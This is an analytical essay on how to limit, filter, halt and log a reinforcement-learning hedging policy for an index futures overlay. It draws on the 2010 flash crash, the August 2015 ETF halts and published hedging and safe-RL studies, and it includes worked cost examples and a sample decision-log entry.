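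Limits cause more trouble for a policy that can't see its own position, like the one Lucius and colleagues trained. In a simulator without limits, not seeing the position does little harm, because the current position is the last one the policy proposed. Under a position clip, the position still follows from the last proposal. Under a rate limit, it depends on a series of earlier trades, so two funds with identical market data could hold positions of −0.2 and −0.5. The policy would propose the same position to both, although the cost and the feasible moves differ. Training such a policy with the limits would not fully help, because it still couldn't tell the two funds' situations apart.

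*Market-making with reinforcement-learning (SAC)* (Bakshaev, 2020) describes a simulated dealer whose only input, in the single-asset version, is its net position. The policy learned to offset client trades in a market whose prices had no trend to exploit. A fund's overlay also needs market data, but adding the current position to the 240 numbers that the network already receives would take almost no extra computation.

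Engineers have seen a related fault, called chattering, in machines. A controller that doesn't account for its filter may keep pushing against a limit while the filter pushes it back, which makes the machine jitter. On a trading desk, each reversal would cost money, although a policy that trades every 25 days has few chances to chatter.

### Penalties and hard limits

A firm can also leave the limit out of the code and subtract points from the training score when the policy exceeds it. Bakshaev uses the penalty

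γS₀M(exp(|q|/M) − 1)

where q is the position, M is the limit, S₀ is the starting price and γ sets the severity. Nothing special happens at M. Going from 99% to 101% of the limit raises the penalty by about 3%, so the policy will cross the line whenever it expects to earn more than that by doing so. Bakshaev didn't rely on the penalty alone. The simulated dealer also had a maximum size for each hedge trade, and the program ended any run in which the position went too far past the limit.

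Heavier penalties reduce a policy's deviations but do not eliminate them. Aubert and colleagues penalised their dealer for straying from the Black-Scholes delta hedge and tried five different weights, starting each run with 100 options sold. As the weight increased 32-fold from the lightest to the heaviest, the remaining gap from the delta hedge fell from 15.48 to 2.93 on their normalised measure. The average loss grew from about 200 to 263, while its standard deviation fell from 14.64 to 5.07. The penalty is therefore a reasonable way to get steadier results in exchange for a higher average loss, but it never set a limit that the dealer could not exceed.

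Some training methods adjust the penalty weight automatically until the policy obeys the limit on average. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) point out in *PROSH* that these methods give no formal guarantee, either during training or for the finished policy. AI Council's *Lessons From RL Systems That Looked Fine Until They Didn't*, a description of a practitioner's talk, makes a similar complaint about penalties when conditions change, but offers no data.

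Hard limits can also rule out the best policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a small example in which the average cost may not exceed 0.5. The best policy takes a risky action half the time and earns a reward of 0.5. A hard block forbids the risky action altogether, so training can never find that policy. The choice should therefore depend on the limit's purpose. A budget for expected shortfall is an average over many outcomes, so it belongs in the training score. A cap on the overlay applies to every trade, and only code that changes or rejects the trade can enforce it.

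Clipping can also be combined with training. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) kept a hard filter in place and penalized the policy in proportion to the square of each correction, which encourages it to propose trades that need no correction. But for a hedge, this would remove a useful warning. A risk manager who sees a proposal of −0.8 can tell that the policy's preferred hedge is much larger than the fund allows. A policy trained to avoid corrections would instead propose −0.6, or −0.4 under the rate limit, and the risk manager would not see the difference. A firm that trains this way may want a second output that gives the hedge the policy would choose without limits.

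### The evidence for training with a filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under narrow conditions, a policy trained and then used behind the same suitable filter can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the limits. The network needs no special knowledge of the filter, because the filter is part of its training environment and it learns what happens when its actions exceed the limits. In tests on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, the filtered policies committed no violations during training and matched or beat the unfiltered ones.

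The proof assumes that the filter intervenes only when necessary, that every run starts from a safe position and that the rules of the environment never change. A simple position clip meets the first condition because it leaves every permitted position unchanged. Markets don't meet the last condition because volatility, trading costs and the behaviour of other investors all change. The proof also assumes that the policy's inputs include everything that determines what can happen next. Under a rate limit, this includes the policy's own position.

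Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues come closest to the comparison a trading firm needs. They flew a small drone along a set path, with a filter to keep it within bounds. A controller trained without the filter followed the path badly once the filter was on, while one trained with the filter and a penalty for the filter's corrections flew more smoothly and accurately. Across their experiments, training with the filter also sped up learning and reduced chattering. They warn that a policy may come to depend on its filter and do badly without it. A firm that trains this way would have to treat a filter failure as a reason to stop the policy, even if the network itself is working.

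More recent work in robotics supports the same conclusion. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that compete in a touchdown game, and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. Unlike a drone's physics, however, market behavior changes over time, and engineers can't repeat a crash the way they can repeat a flight. These results therefore show that the problem is real, but not how much it would cost a fund.

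The most detailed figures from finance are Aubert and colleagues' clipping rates. In their simulation, a dealer quotes prices for an option and hedges in the underlying share, and the simulator clips each hedge trade to what the order book can supply. Each run lasts 250 steps. The last column of the table converts the final rates into clips per 100 runs, assuming those rates count every step of every run.

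| Setting | Highest clipping rate in training | Rate at the end | Clips per 100 runs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 100 options sold | 0.16% | 0.02% | 5 |
| Starts with 100 options owned | 0.19% | 0.12% | 30 |
| Client orders mostly on one side | 25.26% | 0% | 0 |
| Thin market, 100 options sold | 6.59% | below 0.01% | fewer than 3 |

The two lower rows show a policy adapting to a limit during training. When client orders came mostly from one side, the dealer hedged aggressively for a time and hit the limit on a quarter of its steps. It then learned to balance its book by changing its quotes, and the clipping stopped. A fund can't do this because it has no clients whose orders it could attract or discourage.

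Even an average clip rate of 0.12% amounts to nearly one clip for every three runs, and those clips matter far more than the average suggests if they fall on the largest and most urgent trades. With 100 options sold, a full hedge would take about 75 shares, but the trained dealer bought roughly 50. Aubert and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the cost of moving the price. But 50 shares is also the most that their order book can supply in one step, so the limit may have shaped the hedge too. They didn't train a second dealer without the limit, and they chose the size of the order book so that clips would be rare.

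Zhang's tests don't isolate the effect either, because the filter is on throughout training and testing. The claim that the filter also works on a policy trained without it is therefore untested. In the main comparison, Tail-Safe had smaller losses in the worst 1–3% of cases than a baseline that uses the filter alone. Zhang also removed parts of the system one at a time, and reports the effects mostly as arrows for better or worse. One variant kept the filter on but trained the policy for average profit instead of expected shortfall. It obeyed the limits but did not reliably reduce the worst losses, which supports the view that a filter can't make a poor hedging policy good.

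When another variant dropped the sign gate and the tightening of the band, losses near expiry grew and the quadratic program had a solution less often. Removing constraints can't make a solvable problem unsolvable, so the policy must have been getting into worse positions beforehand. That is some evidence that a filter's effects build up over time, which a test of single decisions would miss. The small sample is also a worry, because Zhang mentions sets of 400 and 200 simulated paths, and the worst 2.5% of 200 paths is only five paths.

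Zaznov, Badii and colleagues (2026) provide a better template for a fair test in *TT-DAC-PS*. They trained a policy to sell large blocks of shares, with a cap on how much it could trade at each step, and applied the same constraints to every rival method in a comparison on ten US stocks. Their policy generally had the lowest average trading cost, but they too did not test a version trained without the cap.

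This evidence suggests that a firm can add a loose position clip to a finished policy with little loss of performance, and that a tight rate limit is the strongest reason to train with the limits. The firm should keep the clip in both cases, because training gives no assurance about how the policy will behave in markets that the simulator left out.

### An experiment that would settle the question

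A direct test needs four policies with the same network, training paths and costs. Two would train with the fund's limits and two without, and one policy in each pair would receive the current position as an input. All four would then trade through the same limits and be compared with a constant overlay of −0.3. The training score must be the expected shortfall of the holding and the overlay combined, so that the policies learn to hedge rather than to time the market.

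The test markets should include price jumps and sudden changes in volatility, along with real crises held out of training. Real crises are too few for firm statistics, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulated ones. Researchers should also retrain each policy from many random starting points, because differences between runs could easily exceed the effect of the limits. The main results would be the expected shortfall, the trading costs and the size of the missing hedge on the worst 5% of days, which an average clipping rate would hide.

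The researchers should repeat the test with daily limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, and then raise the floor from −0.6 to −0.4 without retraining. If the policies trained with limits do better only when the daily limit is tight, firms with looser limits can clip the output instead. If they do better only when their inputs include the current position, firms should add that input first. If their advantage disappears once the floor moves, the choice depends on how often the risk committee changes the limits.

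## Whether to stop hedging when liquidity falls

A liquidity halt can block an entire hedging trade, whereas position and rate limits can block part of one. The halt often happens on the day when the fund most wants to hedge, because markets tend to become hard to trade when prices fall fast.

One reason to halt hedging when liquidity falls is that the policy could not learn to trade less when trading becomes expensive. None of the eight inputs that Lucius and colleagues chose measures liquidity, and their simulator kept trading costs fixed. A halt is a crude way to make up for this. Thin markets also tend to produce inputs unlike the training data, so the policy's proposed trades become less reliable when they are also more expensive to carry out.

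However, a halt leaves the portfolio exposed when risk is highest. In tests by Lucius and colleagues, the overlay did best when the VIX was in its highest third. Their performance figures are not very reliable, but a halt triggered by market stress would still stop trading in the conditions a fund wants an overlay for.

### What a halt can measure

The bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest a seller will accept, is easy to observe but also easy to misread. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the main S&P 500 futures contract, the E-Mini, fell 5% in about five minutes and recovered over the next ten. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME, said the E-Mini's spread stayed at one tick (0.25 index points) for most of that hour, then widened to 26 ticks, roughly 60 basis points, for less than a millisecond. That widening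 could have triggered a halt based on continuous readings of the spread, but not one based on a one-minute average, which it raised by less than a thousandth of a tick.

Depth is the quantity that other traders are offering to buy or sell. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes what investigators from the SEC and CFTC, the two US market regulators, found in the E-Mini's order book. The depth that traders could see, within about 10 basis points of the current price, was steady for most of the afternoon. But total buying interest fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and to about 1,000 some four minutes later. A $10 million sale, about 180 contracts at the time, would have been 0.2% of the morning's buying interest but 18% of what remained at the low. Only total buying interest gave a warning, and even that includes orders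 that traders can cancel.

The fund most wants to know its price impact, or how far its trade would move the price, but this is hard to estimate. Duffy said that just before the spread widened, the E-Mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second as several traders sold 1,100 contracts. That is about 1.2% on sales of roughly $60 million, which would suggest 0.2% for a $10 million order. But the market was already falling, so these sales may not have caused the whole drop, and the next seller could have faced a much larger drop. A fund that trades every 25 days has few trades of its own to base a better estimate on.

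Quote age is the time since a price last changed. An old quote can mean a broken data feed or a quiet market, and a new quote can still contain old information. On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the open. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that nearly half the securities held by exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds whose own shares trade on an exchange) did not start trading at the New York Stock Exchange's open. An index recalculated every second from last traded prices would have looked current even though it mixed that morning's prices with Friday's.

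Missing quotes can also warn of poor liquidity, but data cleaning can hide them. Lucius and colleagues discard option quotes that fail checks on spread and delta, which leaves implied volatility missing on 4% of the rows in their data. Some of these gaps reflect poor liquidity, since wide spreads are one cause. The two-day limit on carrying old values forward prevents Friday's reading from filling a gap on a Monday, such as 24 August 2015. The simulator turns any remaining gaps into zeros. If it does this after the program has rescaled the inputs, zero represents the training average, so the network would get average values for the missing inputs even during a crisis. The sample code also has a setting to hold the position when data are missing, which amounts to a simple halt. But this can also stop trading on calm days, because options with strikes far from the current price often lack quotes.

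Changes in liquidity may be more informative than its usual level. SEC staff studied why the prices of 302 of the 1,569 ETFs trading on the morning of 24 August moved far enough to trigger an automatic pause. Average order-book liquidity didn't predict which funds would pause, nor did fund size, usual trading volume or volatility. However, a model with four variables (volume spikes, sudden drops in liquidity, turnover and correlation with the S&P 500) perfectly separated 20 very similar funds into those that paused and those that didn't. This comparison covered only 20 funds on one morning and was made with hindsight, so it can't be used to set a threshold, but it suggests comparing liquidity with its own recent level.

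I would start the overlay with a check on the estimated cost of the actual order, then add one for a sudden fall in total depth if the fund can get that data. A separate check should cover old and missing inputs, because bad data and a thin market need different responses.

### Hold, reduce, hand over or close

Suppose the overlay stands at −0.30, the policy's clipped proposal is −0.40, and trading costs have jumped to 300 basis points. The fund could respond in four ways.

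| Response | Trade | Exposure afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the position | None | $70 million | $0 |
| Trade only to reduce risk | Sell $10 million | $60 million | $300,000 |
| Hand over to a fallback fixed at −0.35 | Sell $5 million | $65 million | $150,000 |
| Close the overlay | Buy $30 million | $100 million | $900,000 |

Leaving the hedge unchanged requires no forecast or working data feed. This suits an index overlay better than an option hedge. If the index falls 10%, a $30 million short and the $100 million holding it hedges both shrink by 10%, so the overlay stays at −0.30 of the holding. But suppose a bank has sold calls and holds half a share per option. If a rise in the share price lifts the delta from 0.5 to 0.8, the bank needs another 0.3 of a share per option, and this gap can keep growing while it waits.

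A rule that permits only risk-reducing trades must use the combined exposure of the holding and the overlay. If the program measured the overlay alone, it would count a move from −0.30 to −0.20 as reducing risk because the position is smaller. It would then let the fund buy $10 million of futures and block it from selling, even though buying would raise the fund's exposure from $70 million to $80 million in a falling market.

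A fallback hedge is most useful when the policy's inputs have failed but the market is still trading normally. In a thin market, it has to trade at the same bad prices as the policy. If the overlay stood at −0.55 when the fallback took over, moving straight to −0.35 would require buying $20 million of futures. The firm should let the fallback move in small steps, or only towards less exposure.

Closing the overlay is the worst automatic response for this fund, since it requires the largest trade and removes the whole hedge. It makes sense only when the overlay itself endangers the fund, for example when the fund can't meet margin calls on its short position.

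### Putting a price on the gap

To decide whether a trade is worth its cost, the fund needs to know what waiting could cost. If the $10 million hedge gap stays open for three days while the index has a daily volatility of 2%, a one-standard-deviation loss is

$10 million × 2% × √3 ≈ $346,000

Filling the gap costs $20,000 at 20 basis points, $100,000 at 100 and $300,000 at 300. All three are below $346,000, so it may seem that the fund should trade at any of these prices.

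But the trading cost is certain and the loss is not. The index could as easily rise, in which case the fund would gain from the missing hedge. The fund may also have to fill the gap later anyway, so waiting saves only the difference between today's cost and the later one. A better rule is to trade now if

gap × (cost now − cost later) < λ × expected shortfall of the gap

where λ is what the fund will pay to remove a dollar of expected shortfall. If returns follow a bell curve, the expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases is about 2.06 standard deviations, or $714,000 over three days. With λ at 10 cents, it's worth $71,000 to avoid that risk. Suppose costs will return to 20 basis points after the three days. Waiting then saves $80,000 if today's cost is 100 basis points and $280,000 if it is 300, so the fund should wait in both cases. If it expects the halt to last ten days, avoiding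 the risk is worth $130,000, and the fund should trade at 100 basis points but still not at 300.

The right threshold is thus about 91 basis points for a three-day halt and 150 for a ten-day one, and nobody knows on the first morning how long the halt will last. The formula also leaves out several things:

- Large falls are more common than a bell curve implies, and volatility can rise well above 2% in a crisis.
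- Prices and liquidity often deteriorate together, so the fund may have to fill the gap at a higher cost and a lower price.
- The fund will pay again to remove the hedge.
- It can sell $3 million now instead of choosing between $10 million and nothing. If price impact makes large orders disproportionately expensive, a small first trade is often the better choice.

### Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting

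With one threshold, a policy can switch on and off repeatedly as trading costs move above and below the threshold. Suppose costs on eight successive days are 40, 110, 95, 105, 90, 60, 45 and 40 basis points. A threshold of 100 basis points stops the policy on day 2, restarts it on day 3, stops it on day 4 and restarts it on day 5. The policy may stop halfway through a change of position.

Engineers avoid this by setting a lower threshold for restarting than for stopping, a design called hysteresis. If the fund stops above 100 and restarts only after two consecutive days below 50, the policy stops once, on day 2, and resumes on day 8. With the single threshold, the fund could have filled its $10 million gap on day 3 for $95,000. Waiting until day 8 reduces that to $40,000 but leaves the fund exposed for five more days. At 10 cents per dollar of expected shortfall, the added risk is worth about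 $92,000, more than the $55,000 saved. In this example, a restart threshold closer to the stopping threshold would have served the fund better.

When trading restarts after a halt, the policy should make a new proposal from current data, because the order it proposed on day 2 may be wrong by day 8. The daily limit of $10 million should still apply. If the program trades only every 25 trading days and skips a date because of a halt, a one-day problem leaves the gap open for 25 trading days, and the one-standard-deviation loss is then $1 million. The program should check again the next day instead. It also makes sense to set a maximum length for a halt, after which a named person has to decide what to do.

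### Simulated hedges in thin markets

The most relevant recent test doesn't include a halt, but it does measure how much a desk saves by trading less. Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions*, compared learned and conventional hedges of a one-year call option in three simulated markets. Each market switches at random between a normal state and a stressed one. A trade worth X costs

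M(sX + κX²)

where s is half the bid-ask spread, κ measures price impact, and M is 1 in the normal state and 5, 10 or 20 in the stressed one. The costs below follow from these settings for a trade worth a tenth of the starting share price.

| Market | Time in the stressed state | Normal cost (basis points) | Stressed cost (basis points) | Tail loss with no hedge, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
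| High liquidity | 6% | 1 | 5 | 10.6 times |
| Middle liquidity | 20% | 6.5 | 65 | 8.5 times |
| Low liquidity | 44% | 33 | 660 | 7.0 times |

The tail loss is the expected shortfall over the worst 5% of paths, before trading costs. The reference hedge follows a standard formula but trades only when the position is more than 0.10 from the formula's delta. The last column shows the danger of never hedging, so it doesn't estimate the harm from a halt of a few days, which would be far smaller.

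Sakuma ranked the hedges by the reserve a desk would need to cover trading costs, plus smaller amounts for funding and margin. The calculation gives extra weight to the most expensive paths as a precaution. Among hedges with a tail loss no higher than the reference's, a learned hedge ranked first only in the low-liquidity market. It ignored any proposed change of 0.075 or less, and its reserve was 4.2% below the reference's. In the other two markets, a conventional hedge whose no-trade band widened when delta was likely to move quickly ranked first, with savings of 0.1% and 1.6%.

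If the desk can accept more risk, the case for trading less grows stronger as liquidity falls. Moving from the reference to a wider band saved about 1 cent of reserve for each extra dollar of tail loss in the high-liquidity market, 9 cents in the middle one and 84 cents in the low one. A fund willing to pay 10 cents to avoid a dollar of expected shortfall would keep the reference in the liquid market, be nearly indifferent in the middle one and trade much less in the illiquid one. This supports hedging less when trading is expensive, but a wider band still lets the desk respond to a large move, which a full halt does not.

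The low-liquidity market is extreme, in that the reference hedge there needs a reserve of 0.147, almost as large as the option's price of 0.168. The networks have no input that shows whether the market is stressed, so they can't wait for it to recover. Sakuma also makes liquidity independent of prices, which leaves out the case that worries a fund most, when the market falls and trading costs rise together. A direct test of halts would link liquidity to prices, give the halt rule a delayed and noisy measure of trading costs, and compare the four responses with a policy that never stops. If a policy given the same measure does as well without a halt, the firm could use halts only for data failures and extreme prices.

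Aubert and colleagues also found that a full hedge can be too expensive. In one experiment, their simulated options dealer traded in a market with a tenth of the usual depth and four times the usual volatility. The learned dealer hedged only part of its risk and had a median loss of 550, compared with 1,015 for a dealer that tried to hedge the full delta. In the normal market, the corresponding losses were 232 and 263. But the learned dealer also changed its quotes to buy back options from clients, so hedging less may explain only part of the improvement.

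### The pauses of 2010 and 2015

The sale at the centre of the 2010 crash was itself a hedge. According to the joint SEC-CFTC report, a large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect an existing share position. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. As Berman explained, it therefore sold much faster than one might have expected, and buyers couldn't keep up. High volume made it look as if the market could absorb more, when total depth showed the opposite. A halt based on depth, or even a limit on price, could have slowed the sale.

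The firms on the other side of the market did pause, and this made things worse. Traders told the investigators that they had cut back or stopped because prices were moving too fast, they had reached their limits on positions and losses, or they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Each firm stopped at its own time and in its own way. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, when almost 500,000 shares changed hands. They then rose more than 25% in five minutes. Any hedger who sold when the shares were down 36% would have paid far more than the costs in the worked example.

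The effect of a halt on the market therefore depends on who stops trading. The firms that withdrew in 2010 normally stood ready to buy, so their pauses removed buyers from a falling market. The fund in the running example is usually a seller when the market falls, so a halt in its overlay removes a sale and may help steady prices. The halt could harm others later if it is still in force when the fund wants to buy back its short position during the recovery.

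A short pause by the exchange may have helped that afternoon. According to Duffy, CME's system stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds after the sudden drop, to let new orders arrive. Berman says prices recovered from about that time. We can't tell from one pause what would have happened without it, and five seconds is too short to matter to a daily hedger.

The trading halts of August 2015 were a bigger obstacle. InvestmentNews reported 1,278 of them, which suggests that many securities stopped, reopened and stopped again. A fund that hedged by shorting an ETF might have been unable to trade, regardless of its own halt rule. Its order might also have gone unfilled when trading reopened. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported that the exchange NYSE Arca limited how far prices could move in its reopening auctions. This kept prices closer together, but it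 left many orders unfilled and slowed the ETFs' recovery.

The wider effect on hedgers is less clear. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined how that morning's events affected linked options and futures, but the agency still called the analysis exploratory. A fund can depend less on one market by arranging beforehand to hedge with either futures or an ETF. Its program should record whether each is open, so that it doesn't count an order sent to a paused market as a hedge.

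### Whether circuit breakers calm or hasten selling

A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that stops trading after a large price move. Supporters say that a pause gives buyers time to arrive and lets firms check whether prices are genuine, which they struggled to do in 2010. Critics point to the magnet effect. As prices approach the level at which trading will stop, investors who still need to sell hurry to do so first, and they may push the price to a level it would not otherwise have reached.

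The evidence here doesn't settle the matter. After the flash crash, the SEC approved a pilot that paused trading in a stock if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Berman called the pilot successful after about a dozen stocks had triggered it. Those cases were enough to find faults in the mechanism but too few to show whether it calmed trading. Because the pilot started with S&P 500 stocks and only later covered others, researchers could in principle compare covered stocks with those not yet covered, but they would need many more large price moves than the early pilot had.

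China's experience supports the critics. Its market-wide circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The two levels were so close that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had a strong reason to hurry. The Trade reported that the circuit breaker stopped trading on its first day, in January 2016, and China's regulator suspended it within the week. The market was already weak, though, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the selling the circuit breaker caused.

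A fund's own halt can produce a small magnet effect too. If the fund trains its policy with a halt when trading costs reach 100 basis points, and includes those costs among the inputs, the policy may learn to build its hedge when costs reach 70 or 80. This could help the fund, because it gets its hedge before the halt stops it from trading. If many funds train their policies in the same way, their early selling could help push costs to 100.

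### Halting and selling together

Similar halt rules can also cause many funds to trade at the same time. In the earlier example, the 1,000 funds would together sell $10 billion, more than twice the size of the 2010 order, although today's market is also larger. If they all stop at 100 basis points and restart at 50, that selling disappears for a while, but the full $10 billion can return on the same morning, just as the market is recovering. Funds could reduce this risk by building up their orders slowly after a halt and by choosing different restart thresholds, though no single fund can tell whether the others have done the same.

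This is one reason central banks are considering limits above the level of the firm. In her June speech in Sintra, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether designers could build public policy goals into AI agents' objectives. She raised these as research questions, without proposing a threshold or rule, and noted that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

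The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that could help answer these questions. Breeden cites Project Logos, which observes agents based on large language models in a simulated financial market to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The speech includes no results. Findings about language models may not apply to a small hedging network, so researchers would also need to test groups of learned hedging policies, with and without shared halt thresholds.

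Designers of a market-wide limit would also have to decide whether to exempt hedges. A stop on all AI trading would prevent the fund from selling futures to protect its holding, even if the fund's own rules allow trades that reduce its exposure. An exemption would be hard to enforce because an exchange can see the order but not the $100 million holding it hedges. An exemption would also have allowed the hedge that overwhelmed the E-Mini market in 2010.

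## What a decision log must record

A fund's orders alone don't show what its policy proposed. In the running example, the policy proposed selling $45 million of index futures, the limits cut that to $10 million, and the market filled $8 million. The broker has a record of only the last two figures. The fund has to record the rest itself, including the data that the network received, at the time of the decision, because it may no longer have that data months later.

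Lucius and colleagues want firms to log raw observations and predicted actions. These records leave out everything that happened between the proposed trade and its fill, as well as the version of the software that proposed the trade.

### One entry in full

The table below is a complete entry for that trade. The market readings, times and version names are made up, and the other figures come from the running example.

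| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Inputs read 15:30:00, proposal 15:30:01, order 15:30:04, entry closed 16:15:00 |
| Position before the trade | −0.30, on a holding of $100 million |
| Raw inputs, latest day | 30-day implied volatility 34%; gap between 91-day and 30-day −5 points; skew 8 points; VIX 35; ten-year yield 4.1%; past volatility 22%, 20% and 15% |
| Age of inputs | Yield one day old, others under a minute; none missing |
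| Inputs after normalisation | +2.0, −3.0, +2.0, +2.0, +1.0, +0.6, +0.4, −0.2 |
| Earlier days in the window | 29 rows, stored as the network received them |
| Model and settings | Weights W-14, normalisation N-14, limits L-9, code C-31, each with its hash |
| Random seed | None; the network's average output was used |
| Proposed action | −0.75 (raw output −0.394) |
| Position clip | −0.75 to −0.60, because the floor is −0.60 |
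| Rate limit | −0.60 to −0.40, because the largest daily change is 0.10 |
| Liquidity check | Passed: estimated cost 18 basis points, threshold 100 |
| Order | Sell $10 million of index futures by 16:00 |
| Fill | $8 million sold, $2 million expired, cost $14,400, overlay now −0.38 |
| Benchmark hedge | Constant −0.30; proposal differs by −0.45, result by −0.08 |

Normalisation puts all the inputs on a common scale by subtracting each input's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If 30-day implied volatility averaged 18% in training with a standard deviation of 8 points, a reading of 34% becomes +2.0. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight in the file changes the code, so the hash identifies the exact version in use even if someone reuses the name W-14.

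Each entry needs all 30 days of inputs because the network uses all 30. A wrong reading stays in the window for 30 trading days, long enough to affect two decisions on a 25-day schedule. Downloading the earlier days again may not reproduce the original inputs, because data vendors correct old prices. The 240 raw numbers and their 240 normalised versions need less than 4 kilobytes of storage per entry, or about a megabyte a year for a policy that trades daily.

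The program should save the proposal before it sends the order and add the fill later. If it writes the whole entry at the end, a crash before then will lose the record of a decision that investigators are especially likely to ask about.

### Missing values and old ones

Lucius and colleagues don't specify whether they replace missing values with zeros before or after normalisation. The table gives the result for two of the inputs if the option quotes fail on the day of the trade, assuming that the gap between 91-day and 30-day volatility averaged 1 point in training with a standard deviation of 2.

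| Input | True reading | Normalised | With a zero put in before | With a zero put in after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day implied volatility | 34% | +2.0 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Gap between 91-day and 30-day | −5 points | −3.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the zero goes in before normalisation, the network receives an implied volatility of 0%, which no stock market has ever had. If it goes in afterwards, the network receives the equivalent of 18%, the level on an average day. Either way the network misses the jump in volatility, but a programmer would look for the two faults in different places. A simple range check would catch an implied volatility of 0% but not a gap of 0 points, which is an ordinary reading.

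The log should record each input value as it arrived, or a marker if nothing arrived, along with the value the program used in its place. If the log holds only normalised inputs, a reader can't tell whether a 0 came from an average reading or a failed data feed.

Old values are harder to spot. If the program carries forward a 20% quote from two days earlier, the network receives +0.25 in the middle of a crash, and only the quote's date reveals the problem.

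Missing values could affect many decisions. If the 4% of rows without implied volatility were scattered at random, about 70% of 30-day windows would contain at least one. Real gaps probably come in clusters, which would lower that share.

### Replaying a decision

With a complete entry, an investigator can rerun the decision by recomputing the normalised inputs from the raw ones, running the stored weights on them, and passing the proposal through the stored limits. The record is consistent if the normalised inputs match the logged values (+2.0 and so on), the proposal is −0.75, and the result after the limits is −0.40. Otherwise, the first mismatch shows where to look. Different processors can give slightly different answers, so the comparison needs a small tolerance. For this fund, a difference of 0.0001 would be $10,000 of futures.

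The investigator can then change one thing and run the decision again. This is how a firm can separate a bad limit from a bad input or a bad model, which it can't do from orders. Suppose the index falls sharply the next day and the fund wants to know why its hedge was so small. Here are three possible explanations:

| Cause | Proposal | Order | Proposal with correct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daily limit was too tight | −0.75 | Sell $10 million | −0.75 |
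| Implied volatility was missing | −0.40 | Sell $10 million | −0.75 |
| The model underreacts to volatility | −0.40 | Sell $10 million | −0.40 |

The orders are identical, but the remedies are completely different. The replay should also apply the limits to the corrected proposal. In the second row, the corrected proposal of −0.75 would still have led to an overlay of −0.40, so the missing data did no harm that day. It would start to affect the overlay a day later, when the limit would allow −0.50.

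Replaying a logged decision can rule out the inputs and the limits as causes of a loss, but it can't show that the model is bad. A sensible hedge often loses money on a single day, so judging the model requires comparing many of its decisions with a benchmark.

Randomness can also prevent an exact replay. Lucius and colleagues describe a policy that, during training, draws its raw output from a bell curve around the network's average. If the standard deviation were 0.2, a draw one standard deviation to either side would change the proposal of −0.75 to about −1.07 or −0.38. They switch the randomness off for testing, and a firm should do the same for live hedging. If it keeps the randomness on, it should log the random draw as well as the seed, because a seed reproduces the draw only if the program has made the same number of earlier draws.

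Lucius and colleagues replay their saved policy each time they build their paper, and suggest running the same check every night on the latest data. This tests whether the software still behaves as expected, but it can reconstruct a past decision only if the firm has kept the data as they stood at the time. Zhang's checklist for repeating experiments is more thorough on software, covering random seeds, package versions, hardware and the exact code version behind each result.

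### Zhang's records of changed trades

Zhang gives the most detailed published design for logging what safeguards do to a learned hedge. At every step, its Tail-Safe filter records which limits are binding, which is tightest, how much of the rate limit the trade used, and how far any limit was relaxed. It also records whether the optimisation found a solution and how long that took.

When the filter changes a trade, the system adds an "Explanation Record" containing the names of the binding limits, the size of the change and an explanatory sentence from a template. For the rate limit, the reason given is "to avoid whipsaw", meaning costly trading back and forth.

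The record can also include a multiplier for each limit, which measures how much closer the filter could get to the proposal if that limit were slightly looser. In the entry above, the floor made no difference to the final hedge, although the position clip seems to have removed $15 million and the rate limit another $20 million. Without the floor, the rate limit would still have produced −0.40. Without the rate limit, the result would have been −0.60. If the fund used the filter with a plain distance measure and a cap of 0.10 on each trade, the multiplier would be 0.35 for the cap and zero for the floor. A firm that clips in sequence can get the same information by logging, for each limit, what the result would have been without it.

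These records explain the change from −0.75 to −0.40, but not why the policy proposed −0.75. The format stores a hash of the inputs rather than the inputs. An auditor can use the hash to check a copy of the data, but not to recover data that has been lost. The format also has no field for the fill or the benchmark hedge.

More seriously, the system explains a trade only if the filter changed it. When missing data lead the policy to propose −0.40, the proposal passes every limit and the system writes no Explanation Record. A bad input that makes the hedge too small will often go unexplained, because small hedges rarely hit limits.

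### Whether a complete record is enough

Zhang presents the filter's records as a self-contained audit trail. The argument for relying on records is that firms already hold human traders to account through limits, records and results, though they cannot inspect the traders' reasoning. Replay also allows tests that nobody can run on a trader, such as repeating a decision with one input changed.

Those tests need care because the inputs move together. The VIX and 30-day implied volatility measure almost the same thing. If an investigator sets the VIX back to 19 and leaves implied volatility at 34%, the network receives a combination that probably wasn't in its training data, and its response may mean little. Changing both is more realistic but doesn't separate their effects.

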